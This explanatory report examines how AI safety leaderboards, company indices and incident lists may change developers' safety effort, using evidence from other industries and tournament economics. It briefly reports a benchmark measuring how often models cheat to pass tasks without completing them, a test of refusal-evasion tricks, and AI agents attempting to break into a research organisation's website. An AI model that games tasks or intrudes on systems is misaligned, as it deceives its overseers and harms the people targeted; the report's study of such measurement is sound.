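# How public rankings and incident lists affect the safety effort of AI developers

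## What is ranked or listed, and how a developer can respond

Public rankings let outsiders compare AI developers, the companies that build and release AI models. Incident lists record what has gone wrong with their products. Buyers consult both when they choose a model, as do journalists and officials when they judge a company. Some publishers hope the publicity will make developers work harder on safety. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the testing company Gray Swan, wants its new safety rankings to set off a "race to the top", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A company can raise its score by making its systems safer, but it can also do so in other ways, some of them much cheaper.

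### Capability leaderboards

A capability leaderboard ranks AI models by how well they perform tasks or please users. The best known is Arena. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major AI laboratory uses it. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company valued at $3.1 billion in its latest round of funding (UA.News, *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*).

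A visitor to Arena's website types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after seeing the names do not count towards the ranking. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often users will prefer one to the other. On the usual chess scale, a model that leads by *d* points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes between the two.

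The gaps at the top are small. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the overall table for October 12 to 18. Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first with 1,525 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1,507. By the formula, an 18-point lead means that Gemini would win about 53 of every 100 votes between the two. The models in second to sixth place were within six points of one another, and their margins of error were between three and eight points, so their order could easily be due to chance.

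Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the public table includes only models that anyone can use and that have received at least 1,000 votes. Developers may also test unreleased versions under code names and see those results privately. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other customers, and Constantin reported that these sales were bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. When it was still called LMArena, the company told its users that their votes had already changed how developers train models and which models they release. If so, a public ranking can influence developers, though in this case it influenced them to please users.

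### Safety leaderboards

Developers readily publish capability test results but seldom publish safety test results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, compares seven prominent models. Only one, Claude Opus 4.5, had published results on more than two of nine common tests of safety and responsible behaviour. The report adds that laboratories do test for safety internally but rarely release the results in a form that outsiders can compare. A missing result is therefore weak evidence that a developer neglects safety.

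A safety leaderboard fills some of those cells. An outside group runs the same safety tests on many models and ranks them by the results. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched one on December 1, 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains how it works. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index is a weighted average of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests and how reliably it answers harmless ones about the same subject, with more weight on refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first.

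The score is based on five tests. Four are adapted from public tests, and Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, which checks whether a model still refuses when a user tries common tricks for getting around refusals. One of the public tests, Scale Labs' FORTRESS, pairs every malicious request with a similar harmless one.

The company collects the answers itself. It queries closed models through their developers' services, and runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines without separate safety filters. A developer's filter can therefore raise the score of a closed model but not of an open-weight one. This approach makes sense if the goal is to measure what a determined attacker could get from each model, but it means the ranking compares closed models plus any filters around them with open-weight models alone.

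The launch version of the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends on judgment or context. Industry partners helped to pick the harms, and NVIDIA and Microsoft developed the list of risks behind the index (*NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). NVIDIA also publishes its own AI models.

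Safety leaderboards test different things, so a model's rank on one may be a poor guide to its rank on another. Gray Swan's tracker, which came out on the same day, has 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often a model cheats to score well on a task without completing it. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica.

### Company indices

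The similarly named AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades companies. It is a company index, meaning a published set of grades or scores for developers' practices. The publisher bases these on indicators, which are individual scored items such as whether a company's whistleblowing policy is public.

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment and "existential safety" (a company's plans for keeping highly advanced AI under control). The institute's staff gathered public material such as research papers, test results and the documents that developers release with their models. They also surveyed the companies about topics with little public information, including whistleblower protection. Collection stopped on June 3, 2026.

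Seven outside experts then read the evidence on each company and gave it a grade from A to F in each domain. They judged against absolute standards, so all nine companies could earn an A. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's grades confidential. Anthropic came first and Mistral last.

The institute also tells each company how to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort", but some of these recommendations take much more work than others. It advises DeepSeek to publish a full safety framework and to set up and publicise a whistleblower policy, and it advises xAI to build a substantial safety team. A company that already has a whistleblower policy could publicise it in an afternoon, while building a safety team means hiring people for years.

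### Incident lists

An incident list is a public record of failures or harms involving AI systems, and it usually names the system or the developer. A prominent example is the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone may submit a report, and editors decide which to include. The database held more than 5,000 reports by January 2026 and had over 400,000 users in 2025 (McGregor, 2026, *Funding the AIID*).

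The editors distinguish reports from incidents. A report is a source, such as a news article or a court filing, and an incident is the event it describes, so ten articles about one crash count as one incident. An incident must involve alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, and an AI system must have played an important part in it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, suggest asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The database contains public allegations, and the editors do not rule on whether they are true.

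Each entry has separate fields for the developer, which built the system, and the deployer, which put it to use. The two often differ, and sometimes the sources do not identify the developer. In Incident 1828, AI agents operated by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, in late October 2026. Epoch did not name the models or their developers in its account because it had not verified which ones they were.

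Readers can count the entries in an incident list even though nobody scores them, but the counts need careful interpretation. Stanford HAI reported that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor of news in many languages, which counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors, and its coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. It also depends heavily on one person. The contributor table on its *About* page shows 902 new incidents from Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, and 93 from the next named contributor.

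Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against reading the incident counts as rates. Many of the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo because he had gone back through the local press there. He explains that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and do not measure how often a particular company's systems caused harm. The largest group in that batch, 27 incidents, concerned scams and impersonation, where the immediate wrongdoer is usually a criminal using someone else's tool.

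### Effort, disclosure, concealment and gaming

A developer that finds itself on one of these rankings or lists can respond in several ways.

- **Safety effort** is the staff, money, computing power and time that a developer spends on making its systems safer, including any delay it accepts for that purpose.
- **Disclosure** is making safety-relevant information public that was not public before, whether or not practice changes.
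- **Concealment** is withholding, delaying, blurring or falsifying such information. It includes not looking for problems that one would have to report.
- **Gaming** is raising a score without a matching gain in the thing the publisher set out to measure.

A developer can raise its score in different ways, as an invented example shows. Suppose an index awards up to 50 points for a test of 500 harmful requests, with one point for every ten refusals, and up to 50 points for five safety documents, with ten points for each one that is public. A developer called Corvane refuses 350 of the requests and has published two of the documents, so it scores 35 plus 20, or 55. A year later it scores 65. The table gives four histories that would produce those ten extra points. Its third column shows what would happen if someone tried 500 requests of the same kind that Corvane had never seen.

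| Source of the ten points | Refusals on the test | Refusals on new requests | Safety effort | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better safeguards | 350 → 450 | 350 → 450 | Up | Unchanged |
| Publishing an old document | 350 | 350 | Unchanged | Up |
| Training on the test | 350 → 450 | 350 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A change in the scoring rules | 350 | 350 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In the first history, Corvane puts eight engineers on the problem and delays a release for six weeks while they improve its safeguards. The model now refuses harmful requests it would have answered before, including ones that appear on no test. This is the response publishers hope for. But effort is only what a developer puts in, and it doesn't guarantee a result. If the engineers had failed, Corvane's effort would have risen just as much and its score would have stayed at 55.

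In the second case, someone in Corvane's legal department uploads a whistleblowing policy that has been in force for three years. Staff are no better protected than before, but they and journalists can now hold the company to the text. Whether the upload counts as gaming depends on what the indicator is meant to measure. The ten-point gain reflects a real change if the publisher wants to measure openness. But if the aim is to measure protection for whistleblowers, the old score was too low and the new one is right, so it would be a mistake to read the gain as a year's improvement.

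Training a model on the test questions is gaming by any definition. For example, an engineer might find 100 test requests that the model answers and train it to refuse those wordings, but the model would still answer the same requests worded differently. Test makers can make this harder by keeping some questions secret. Scale Labs does this for its own leaderboard, which uses a private set of FORTRESS requests alongside the public one.

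In the last history, Corvane gains ten points without changing anything. The publisher used to require the full text of a safety framework for those points but now accepts a summary, and Corvane has had a summary on its website for years. Readers can detect this only if the publisher keeps a record of its rules. Arena has logged every change to its ranking method since July 2025.

Concealment is not in the table because it protects a score but seldom raises it. Suppose Corvane's own researchers discover that the model's safeguards fail after a long conversation, which the index does not test. The company can keep the finding to itself, or it can cancel the next round of such research so that it finds nothing more. Its score stays at 65 either way. Concealment helps a company more directly on an incident list, because an event that never becomes public is not listed.

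A real developer may do several of these things in the same year, and the total alone will not separate them.

### The publisher's task

Someone who wants a ranking or list to raise safety effort has to consider the audience first, then the form of the score. A developer will care about a low score if somebody it depends on cares, such as customers, staff, investors or a regulator. A ranking makes developers compete with one another, and only one can be first, while any number can meet a fixed pass mark.

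The publisher then has to compile the data by running tests, asking the companies, or collecting what others have reported. Each method gives developers a different way to influence the result. Two tasks after publication are easy to neglect: checking whether higher scores came from gaming, and measuring whether the publication increased safety effort. The second task requires a comparison group of similar firms that nobody ranked or named, to estimate what would have happened anyway. Such firms are scarce in AI because an index that aims to cover the leading companies leaves few comparable ones out.

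## Choosing the audience that will make developers respond

Most of the evidence on which audiences make companies respond to a published score comes from outside AI. Governments and campaigners have published safety records and rankings for decades. Researchers have tried to work out whose reactions influenced the companies, and have found that it was not always the audience the publisher had in mind.

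### Investors

The Toxics Release Inventory, the first record of its kind, is a public database of industrial pollution in the United States. A 1986 law requires manufacturing plants that release more than a threshold amount of a listed toxic substance to report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the figures.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory had negative abnormal returns when the agency first published the figures in June 1989, meaning that their shares did worse than the movement of the whole market would explain. The companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. Journalists were also more likely to write about a company's releases if its figures were high.

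A falling share price shows only that investors noticed. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that companies with the largest price falls later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. They read this as a sign that financial markets can push companies to pollute less.

That reading is plausible, but the pattern could have other causes. The companies whose figures shocked investors may have shocked neighbours and regulators just as much. They may also have had the most waste that was cheap to eliminate. Other people were certainly paying attention too. After a change in the reporting rules in 1998, news coverage of the inventory lowered the sale prices of homes within half a mile of the largest reporting polluters.

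Supporters of the inventory often cite a bigger number from the Environmental Protection Agency, a drop of about 43% in reported releases over the first eleven years. But every plant above the threshold had to report, so there is no obvious comparison group, and the companies supplied the figures themselves and could misreport them. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, noted that the existing research consisted mainly of stock-market studies like Hamilton's, which do not show why releases fell.

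Mining provides much better evidence. Since 2000 the US mine safety agency has published inspection results, violations and injuries for every mine on its website. In 2010, after an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia, Congress ordered mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, to include their safety violations in their financial reports. The information was already public, so any effect had to come from showing it to a different audience.

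Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to do this with mines whose owners did not. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group:

effect = (affected mines after − affected mines before) − (other mines after − other mines before)

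In an invented example, citations for violations fall from 10 to 8 per hundred hours of inspection at the affected mines and from 10 to 9 at the others. The estimated effect is a fall of one citation per hundred hours, because the change at the other mines suggests that the rest of the fall would have happened anyway. This estimate is valid only if citations would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. Christensen and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups' trends from 2000 to mid-2010. They also found that both groups had responded alike to an earlier safety law, which followed similar disasters but applied to all mines.

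Citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% at the affected mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. The injury figure matters more, since citations could fall merely because inspectors became lenient. The less serious citations, which owners could leave out of their reports, did not rise, so inspectors do not seem to have been downgrading violations to spare the owners. Safety also cost money, because output per hour of work fell at the affected coal mines, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

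When an inspector finds an imminent danger at a mine, a US-listed owner must now tell investors within four business days. The study also found that share prices fell by an average of 0.41% around these announcements, and that mutual funds reduced their holdings in the quarters when the owners made them. Funds that advertised socially responsible investing sold the most. Both reactions were larger than for safety citations that appeared only on the agency's website, even though the website usually published the news first. That site ranked about 54,500th among US websites by traffic.

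This suggests that an incident list can do as much good by delivering known facts to people who will act on them as by collecting new ones. But an outside publisher has less power than Congress. The mining law made companies report the violations in their own financial filings, so executives could hardly deny knowing about them. An email from a nonprofit to the same investors might do much less.

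### Customers

In 1996 Congress required American water suppliers to send their customers an annual report on the quality of their drinking water, including any violations of legal standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Their results suggest that larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to customers, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%. Severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to a summary by the Transparency Policy Project.

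A later national study, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead's *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2022), makes it seem doubtful that customers read the reports and complained. It used the fact that the rules depended on a supplier's size. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only had to provide the report on request. Those with 501 to 9,999 had to publish it, for instance in a local newspaper, and those with 10,000 or more had to mail it. Those with at least 100,000 also had to post it online.

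The researchers matched suppliers on either side of each threshold that had similar characteristics and similar records before the law, and compared how their violations changed. They counted only health-related violations, such as too much of a contaminant in the water. Disclosure reduced these by about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least the four years they could observe. But there was only weak evidence that mailing the report or posting it online added anything. If customer pressure had caused the reduction, mailing the report to every customer should have worked better than putting a notice in the newspaper.

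Customers also had little power over their supplier. Nearly all suppliers are local monopolies, and half of those in the study were publicly owned. A household can switch to bottled water, but Baker and colleagues estimate that drinking accounts for only about 3% of household water use, so the supplier would lose few sales. The effect did not depend on customers' incomes, which is further evidence against commercial pressure as the cause.

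Voters might have pressured suppliers through local politics. The researchers consider this unlikely too, because the effect did not vary with an area's demographics or political leanings. This argument is weaker, since people of all parties dislike contaminated water and might complain about it equally.

Their preferred explanation is that suppliers learned from measuring and reporting their own performance, and then improved how they worked. They reached it mostly by ruling out other explanations, because they had no data on what happened inside the suppliers. They also could not check nationally whether suppliers had sampled their water strategically to avoid detecting violations, which earlier research had found in Massachusetts.

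If the explanation is right, it matters who does the measuring. The water law made each supplier compile its own report. When an outside group tests a developer's model and publishes a rank, the developer doesn't have to measure anything. A company index is closer to the water reports when its publisher asks developers detailed questions about their own practices and they answer.

### Professional pride and peer status

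Several American states publish report cards on heart surgeons, partly to help patients choose. Few patients use such information, according to an article about the economist Jonathan Kolstad in the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. But Kolstad found that surgeons responded to the report cards.

A surgeon with a poor score has two reasons to improve: the risk of losing patients and the discomfort of learning that colleagues do better. Kolstad's 2013 paper, *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, separates the two using report cards from Pennsylvania. He estimated how much the published scores changed demand for each surgeon, and therefore how much money was at stake. He also estimated how much surgeons learned from the scores about their own performance, apart from any change in demand. Surgeons responded about four times as strongly to this new information as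 to the financial incentive.

Surgeons already knew which of their patients had died. The report cards added a comparison with other surgeons, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. Similarly, an AI developer's safety staff may learn little from their own model's overall score if they have already run similar tests. They are more likely to learn from competitors' results on the same questions.

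A surgeon named in a report card can decide to operate differently, but the people at an AI developer who feel embarrassed by a low score may not control the budget. The Aid Transparency Index is a closer parallel because it ranks organisations. It compares government agencies and other aid donors by how much they publish about their spending. In *A Race to the Top?*, Honig and Weaver (2019) studied the index's effect using statistics on donors' transparency and interviews with people in the aid world.

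Weaver (2018), in *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?*, reports that senior officials at donor agencies cared about their scores, mostly because they worried about their standing among other donors. They did not expect a better score to bring material rewards. They could also improve their scores by changing policy and assigning staff to reporting. The index also had some effect through outside politics, because it gave reformers and the legislators who fund aid agencies a clear standard to point to.

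The publisher, Publish What You Fund, managed this with fewer than ten staff and a budget of about £600,000 in 2017. It talked regularly with the agencies it was rating, and Weaver thinks those conversations helped spread its standards among their staff. Her account is a congratulatory guest post on the publisher's blog, but she also reports where the index failed. Agencies whose main job is aid, such as USAID, were much more responsive than agencies like the US Department of Defense, for which aid is a sideline.

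An AI company that sees itself as a leader in safety may likewise care about its place in a safety ranking, while one that sees itself as a maker of cheap, capable models may not. The aid study also covers only disclosure. Publishing more aid data is fairly cheap and visible to other donors, whereas a developer's safety effort can be expensive and hard for its peers to see.

### Peers and insurers in private

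Peers can also put pressure on a company without publicity. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and rate each plant. INPO shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives and insurer but not with the public.

According to slides from a presentation at CSIS, a Washington research institute, INPO can take its concerns to the company's board after a bad rating, and its pressure can lead to a change of executives or even the shutdown of a plant. The rating also affects the plant's insurance premium and coverage. INPO did not start with this authority. After some members challenged it during its first five years, senior executives reviewed the organisation and gave it more power. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*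 from the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, calls the arrangement unique because the industry oversees INPO but has given it ample authority to press individual members for change.

The operators had an unusually strong reason to accept this. As the title of Rees's history of the scheme, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests, a serious accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them. A chief executive therefore had good reason to worry about a badly run plant in another state.

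Rees considers the self-regulation a success, and so do the people who ran it. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that INPO's president and a former chairman told the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill how self-regulation had transformed safety in their industry. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from private ratings, because all the US operators belonged to INPO, which leaves no comparison group, and the accident also changed how the federal regulator worked. The commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, said the commission might recommend a similar body for oil drilling, but in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal (2010)).

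Confidentiality appeals to anyone who wants developers to reveal their problems, because an operator can show INPO's inspectors a fault without the press reporting it. But outsiders then have to trust the inspectors, and developers could easily ignore a private rating that no insurer, board or regulator backed.

### Audiences for AI safety scores

Business customers look like a promising audience. A bank that builds a service on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer trained and tested the model. Developers that sell mainly to businesses also disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of transparency. The four business-focused developers averaged 68 points, more than double the average of the seven that served both businesses and consumers.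 The gap was widest in disclosure about what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power.

Wan and colleagues suggest that business buyers give developers a greater incentive to be open. They quote IBM, which scored 95, advertising its models to companies as trustworthy. This shows that IBM expects some buyers to care, but the scores are weak evidence that buyers caused the differences in openness between developers.

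The scores are harder to compare because seven developers prepared their own transparency reports, while the research team compiled the other six from public material. Developers that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. All four business-focused companies wrote their own, compared with only two of the seven hybrids, which served both markets. The table therefore includes only the seven developers that prepared their own reports.

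| Developer | Customers | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | 95 |
| Writer | Businesses | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | 66 |
| Google | Both | 41 |
| Amazon | Businesses | 39 |
| OpenAI | Both | 35 |
| Meta | Consumers | 31 |

There is still a gap, but it comes from three of the four business-focused developers. The fourth, Amazon, falls between Google and OpenAI. The categories are also rough, because Wan and colleagues counted a developer as hybrid if it offered both a mobile app and paid access to its model for programmers, however much of its revenue came from businesses.

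The choice of companies may have widened the gap further. The researchers approached 23 companies. They scored prominent developers such as Anthropic and xAI even when they did not submit a report, but left ten others unscored. One of those ten said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, also declined. If secretive business-focused companies tended to drop out while secretive hybrids stayed in, the comparison makes the business-focused group look more transparent than it is.

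The high scores have other possible explanations. IBM and AI21 Labs release their models' weights, and developers that do so tend to be more open in general. A developer facing copyright lawsuits has a reason to say little about its training data, whoever its customers are. Having business customers also did not make Amazon open in 2023, when it scored 12, the lowest score in the index's history. Its score has since risen to 39, but the indicators have changed, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

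The index measures disclosure, so even if buyers did cause the gap, that wouldn't show that they increase safety effort. A buyer might be satisfied with a thorough document about training data and never ask how many people work on safety.

Government departments are business customers with the extra power to write a safety requirement into a contract. The developer then knows exactly what it will lose by falling short, which was not true of the water suppliers and their customers. A department needs a standard it can defend to a losing bidder, so a rank that changes whenever a competitor releases a model would serve it badly.

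Insurers could charge AI developers higher premiums for poor safety, as they do with nuclear plants. But nuclear insurers see inspection results for the plants they cover. A safety leaderboard shows how models answer test questions, and an insurer would want to know whether those answers predict claims. An incident list seems closer to what insurers need, but they could not set premiums from the number of incidents without knowing the rate.

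The effect of a score on investors will probably depend on the company. For a developer that earns nearly all its money from AI models, a serious safety failure could threaten the whole business. Google and Amazon have many other sources of income, so the same news would matter less to their shareholders. In mining, the announcements that moved share prices concerned imminent dangers, which could lead to fines or the closure of a mine. A drop of three places in a ranking has no such direct consequence. Investors would have more reason to react if a low score led to lost contracts or action by a regulator.

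Staff are the easiest audience to reach. The surgeons and the aid officials responded mainly out of pride and concern for status, and AI researchers also follow one another's work closely. People inside AI companies seem willing to spend time on a score. When Wan and colleagues sent developers their draft scores, the companies corrected, clarified or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 of the 100 indicators, and their scores rose by almost ten points. Some of this came from correcting mistakes, and none of it required safer models.

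A publisher could appeal to professional pride by sending each developer its results on each question, alongside competitors' results, before the ranking comes out. The right recipient is someone who can assign engineers to a problem, since a communications department is more likely to prepare a statement.

A publisher can also test an audience before building a ranking for it. To find out whether business buyers care, for example, it could send a safety comparison to a random half of a group of companies that are about to choose a model. If both halves then ask developers the same questions and buy the same models, developers have little reason to worry about what those buyers think of their scores.

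## Choosing a rank, a grade or a pass mark: how leaders and laggards respond

Once a publisher knows whose opinion developers care about, it has to decide what to show that audience. It can rank the developers, grade each one, or announce which ones meet a fixed pass mark. The choice affects which developers have a reason to try harder. Leaders, near the top of the ranking, may respond quite differently from laggards near the bottom.

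### Close and lopsided contests

In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, the economists Lazear and Rosen (1981) worked out how hard people try when only their rank counts. They wanted to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled. They argued that the president's salary works as a prize, and that the hope of winning it makes people in junior positions work harder.

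In their model two contestants compete and the higher score wins. It is easy to extend it to contestants who start from different levels:

score = starting level + effort + luck

Luck covers whatever a contestant can't control. In a safety ranking, it would include which test questions the publisher happened to pick. Each extra point of effort costs more than the last, so a contestant keeps going until the next point costs as much as it is worth:

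cost of one more point = prize × chance that one more point changes the order

Suppose two developers compete for first place in a safety ranking, and first place is worth 100 more than second. Adding *e* points of effort costs *e*²/2, so one more point costs about *e*. The difference in their luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The chance that one more point changes the order is then about 0.04 × exp(−gap²/200), where the gap is how many points apart they are before luck is added.

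If the developers start level, extra work has a 4% chance of changing the result, and each developer adds about 4 points of effort. If one starts 20 points ahead, that chance falls to about 0.5%, and each adds about half a point. The leader eases off as much as the laggard because extra work is unlikely to change the result for either of them.

A more accurate test makes this worse for unequal developers. If the standard deviation were 20 instead of 10, two evenly matched developers would each add only 2 points, but two developers 20 points apart would each add 1.2. More luck in the result gives both of them a reason to try, because the laggard might win and the leader might lose.

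Lazear and Rosen's remedy for unequal contestants is a handicap, as in golf. In the example, a 20-point head start for the laggard would bring both developers back to 4 points of effort. A publisher can't add 20 points to a dangerous model's safety score without misleading the people who rely on it. It could publish a second table that ranks developers by how much they have improved, which gives everyone the same starting point. But leaders have less room to improve, and a developer might delay some of this year's improvements so that they count in next year's table.

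### Where to put a pass mark

Lazear and Rosen also showed that a fixed standard can give people the same incentive as competing against a rival. When developers are unequal, how high the standard is set determines which of them make an effort.

Suppose the two developers 20 points apart start at 60 and 80, and the publisher announces who has passed instead of ranking them. A pass is worth 100. A rival's luck no longer matters, so the relevant standard deviation falls from 10 to about 7. The table shows how many points of effort each developer would add.

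| What the publisher announces | Developer starting at 60 | Developer starting at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developer ranks first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Who passes a mark of 65 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Who passes a mark of 85 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

A pass mark works best on developers that start slightly below it, because those far above will probably pass anyway and those far below will probably fail whatever they do. Letter grades are a series of pass marks, so they can give several developers a target within reach. With grade boundaries at 65 and 85, for example, developers scoring slightly below either one would have a reason to improve.

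The example may overstate the value of a pass by assuming it is worth as much as first place. A developer ranked first can advertise that it is the safest, but a pass shared with eight competitors may impress nobody. A pass is worth more if failing has a consequence, such as losing access to government contracts.

A pass mark also depends more than a rank does on the test staying the same. As Lazear and Rosen point out, an error that affects everyone equally cancels out when contestants are compared with one another, but not when they face a fixed standard. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had introduced 55 new indicators out of 100 and made several others stricter. With a pass mark of 50, a company could have gone from a pass to a fail without withdrawing any information.

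### People who learn their rank

People may care about their place for its own sake, whereas in the contest model they care about it only because of the prize. Gill, Kissová and colleagues (2015), in *First-place loving and last-place loathing*, tested this on 306 students at the University of Oxford. In groups of 17, the students spent six rounds finding words in a grid of letters and adding up pairs of numbers. They all earned £20, however well they did. In most of the groups, students learned their own rank after every round.

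The researchers compared students who had the same score but different ranks, often because the rules broke ties at random. This separated the effect of rank from that of ability, since able students tend to come first and then do well again. Coming first led students to score 21% above the average in the next round, and coming last led them to score 13% above it. A rank of ninth or tenth lowered the next score by more than 10%.

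This pattern should encourage anyone who publishes rankings, because pride and embarrassment would keep leaders and laggards working even when the contest model predicts that they will give up. The ranked groups scored about 20% higher overall than the groups that received no ranks, and even the students in the middle did better than those in the unranked groups. Whether students learned their ranks in private or in front of the others made no significant difference.

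Experiments in workplaces have been less encouraging. Barankay's *Rank Incentives* describes a three-year randomised trial with furniture salespeople who already knew how they ranked. When he stopped telling some of them their rank, their sales rose by 11%. Only men changed their performance. Salespeople also shifted their effort between brands of furniture, and the ranks had a larger effect where they had more scope to do so. AI developers can similarly move staff from unscored safety work to whatever a ranking covers.

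Barankay's *Rankings and Social Tournaments* reports an online experiment in which workers who learned their rank were less productive and less likely to come back for more work. He told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Ranking Employees*, that people at the top see no reason to try harder and people far behind lose heart. The contest model would predict this, but the opposite happened in Oxford.

Friendship can also weaken the effect of a ranking. Ashraf (2021) gave workers in a sweater factory their performance ranks, some privately and some publicly. Private ranks had no effect on average productivity, and public ranks lowered it. Workers who had been outperforming their friends slowed down, but only if their colleagues could see the ranks.

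The differences between these settings may explain the conflicting results. The Oxford students had nothing to gain except a better rank, and they spent only about 90 minutes in the laboratory. The salespeople earned commission, so they had a strong reason to sell furniture with or without a ranking. AI developers are more like the salespeople, since they already compete for customers and have many other uses for their staff. But a company can respond in ways an individual can't, such as by hiring a team to fix its weakest area.

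### Firms and hospitals with poor ratings

*Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) used a major rating agency's decision to expand the scope of its environmental ratings as a natural experiment on more than 650 American firms. According to Chicago Booth's summary, *One way to tame polluters*, firms with poor ratings tended to cut their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none. The improvements were largest among poorly rated firms that could improve cheaply.

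The rating's audience may help to explain this. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) explains that the ratings helped investors to choose "socially responsible" companies and avoid irresponsible ones. A poor rating was rather like failing a pass mark for a firm that investors were close to avoiding, while a firm with a good rating had little more to gain from it. According to a short summary of the paper, firms in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve, perhaps because they expected a regulator to notice.

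Good ratings may even make companies behave worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of some of the first ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance risks, which KLD Research & Analytics issued in the early 1990s. The researchers expected the ratings to improve companies' behaviour, but found that favourable ones made it worse.

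Regression to the mean could produce some of this pattern even if firms did not respond to the ratings. A firm rated poorly after an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year, and a firm rated well after an unusually good year will probably do worse. Comparing rated firms with unrated ones solves the problem only if the unrated firms had equally unusual years.

Ratings can also affect a rated firm's competitors. According to Chicago Booth, Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley found that rated firms cut their emissions more when their peers were also rated, and that rated peers could influence unrated firms. Each rating may therefore have more effect when a publisher covers most of an industry than when it covers a few firms.

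A firm's emissions can fall for reasons other than effort. A study of Wisconsin hospitals looked at effort directly. In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) asked three groups of hospitals what they were doing to improve care: those rated in a public report, those that received their results privately, and those that received no report. The publicly rated hospitals were doing more, especially in areas where the report had shown them to be weak.

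A follow-up by Hibbard and her colleagues, *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), found that care had improved in a clinical area the public report covered. The hospitals had not gained or lost a significant share of patients, so concern for reputation is a more likely explanation than lost business. This is good evidence that publicity adds to the effect of private feedback, especially for laggards. It isn't conclusive, because the hospitals in the public report were from one part of the state and not chosen at random. Hospitals also described their own efforts, and those with bad publicity had the most reason to exaggerate.

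### Large AI developers in the middle

If developers behave like these firms and hospitals, they will work harder to get away from the bottom of a ranking than to reach the top. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index offers some support for this. It covered five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most advanced AI, and they scored between 31 (Meta) and 46 (Anthropic). That put them below the top three companies in the index, which all scored at least 66, and above the bottom three, which scored 18 or less.

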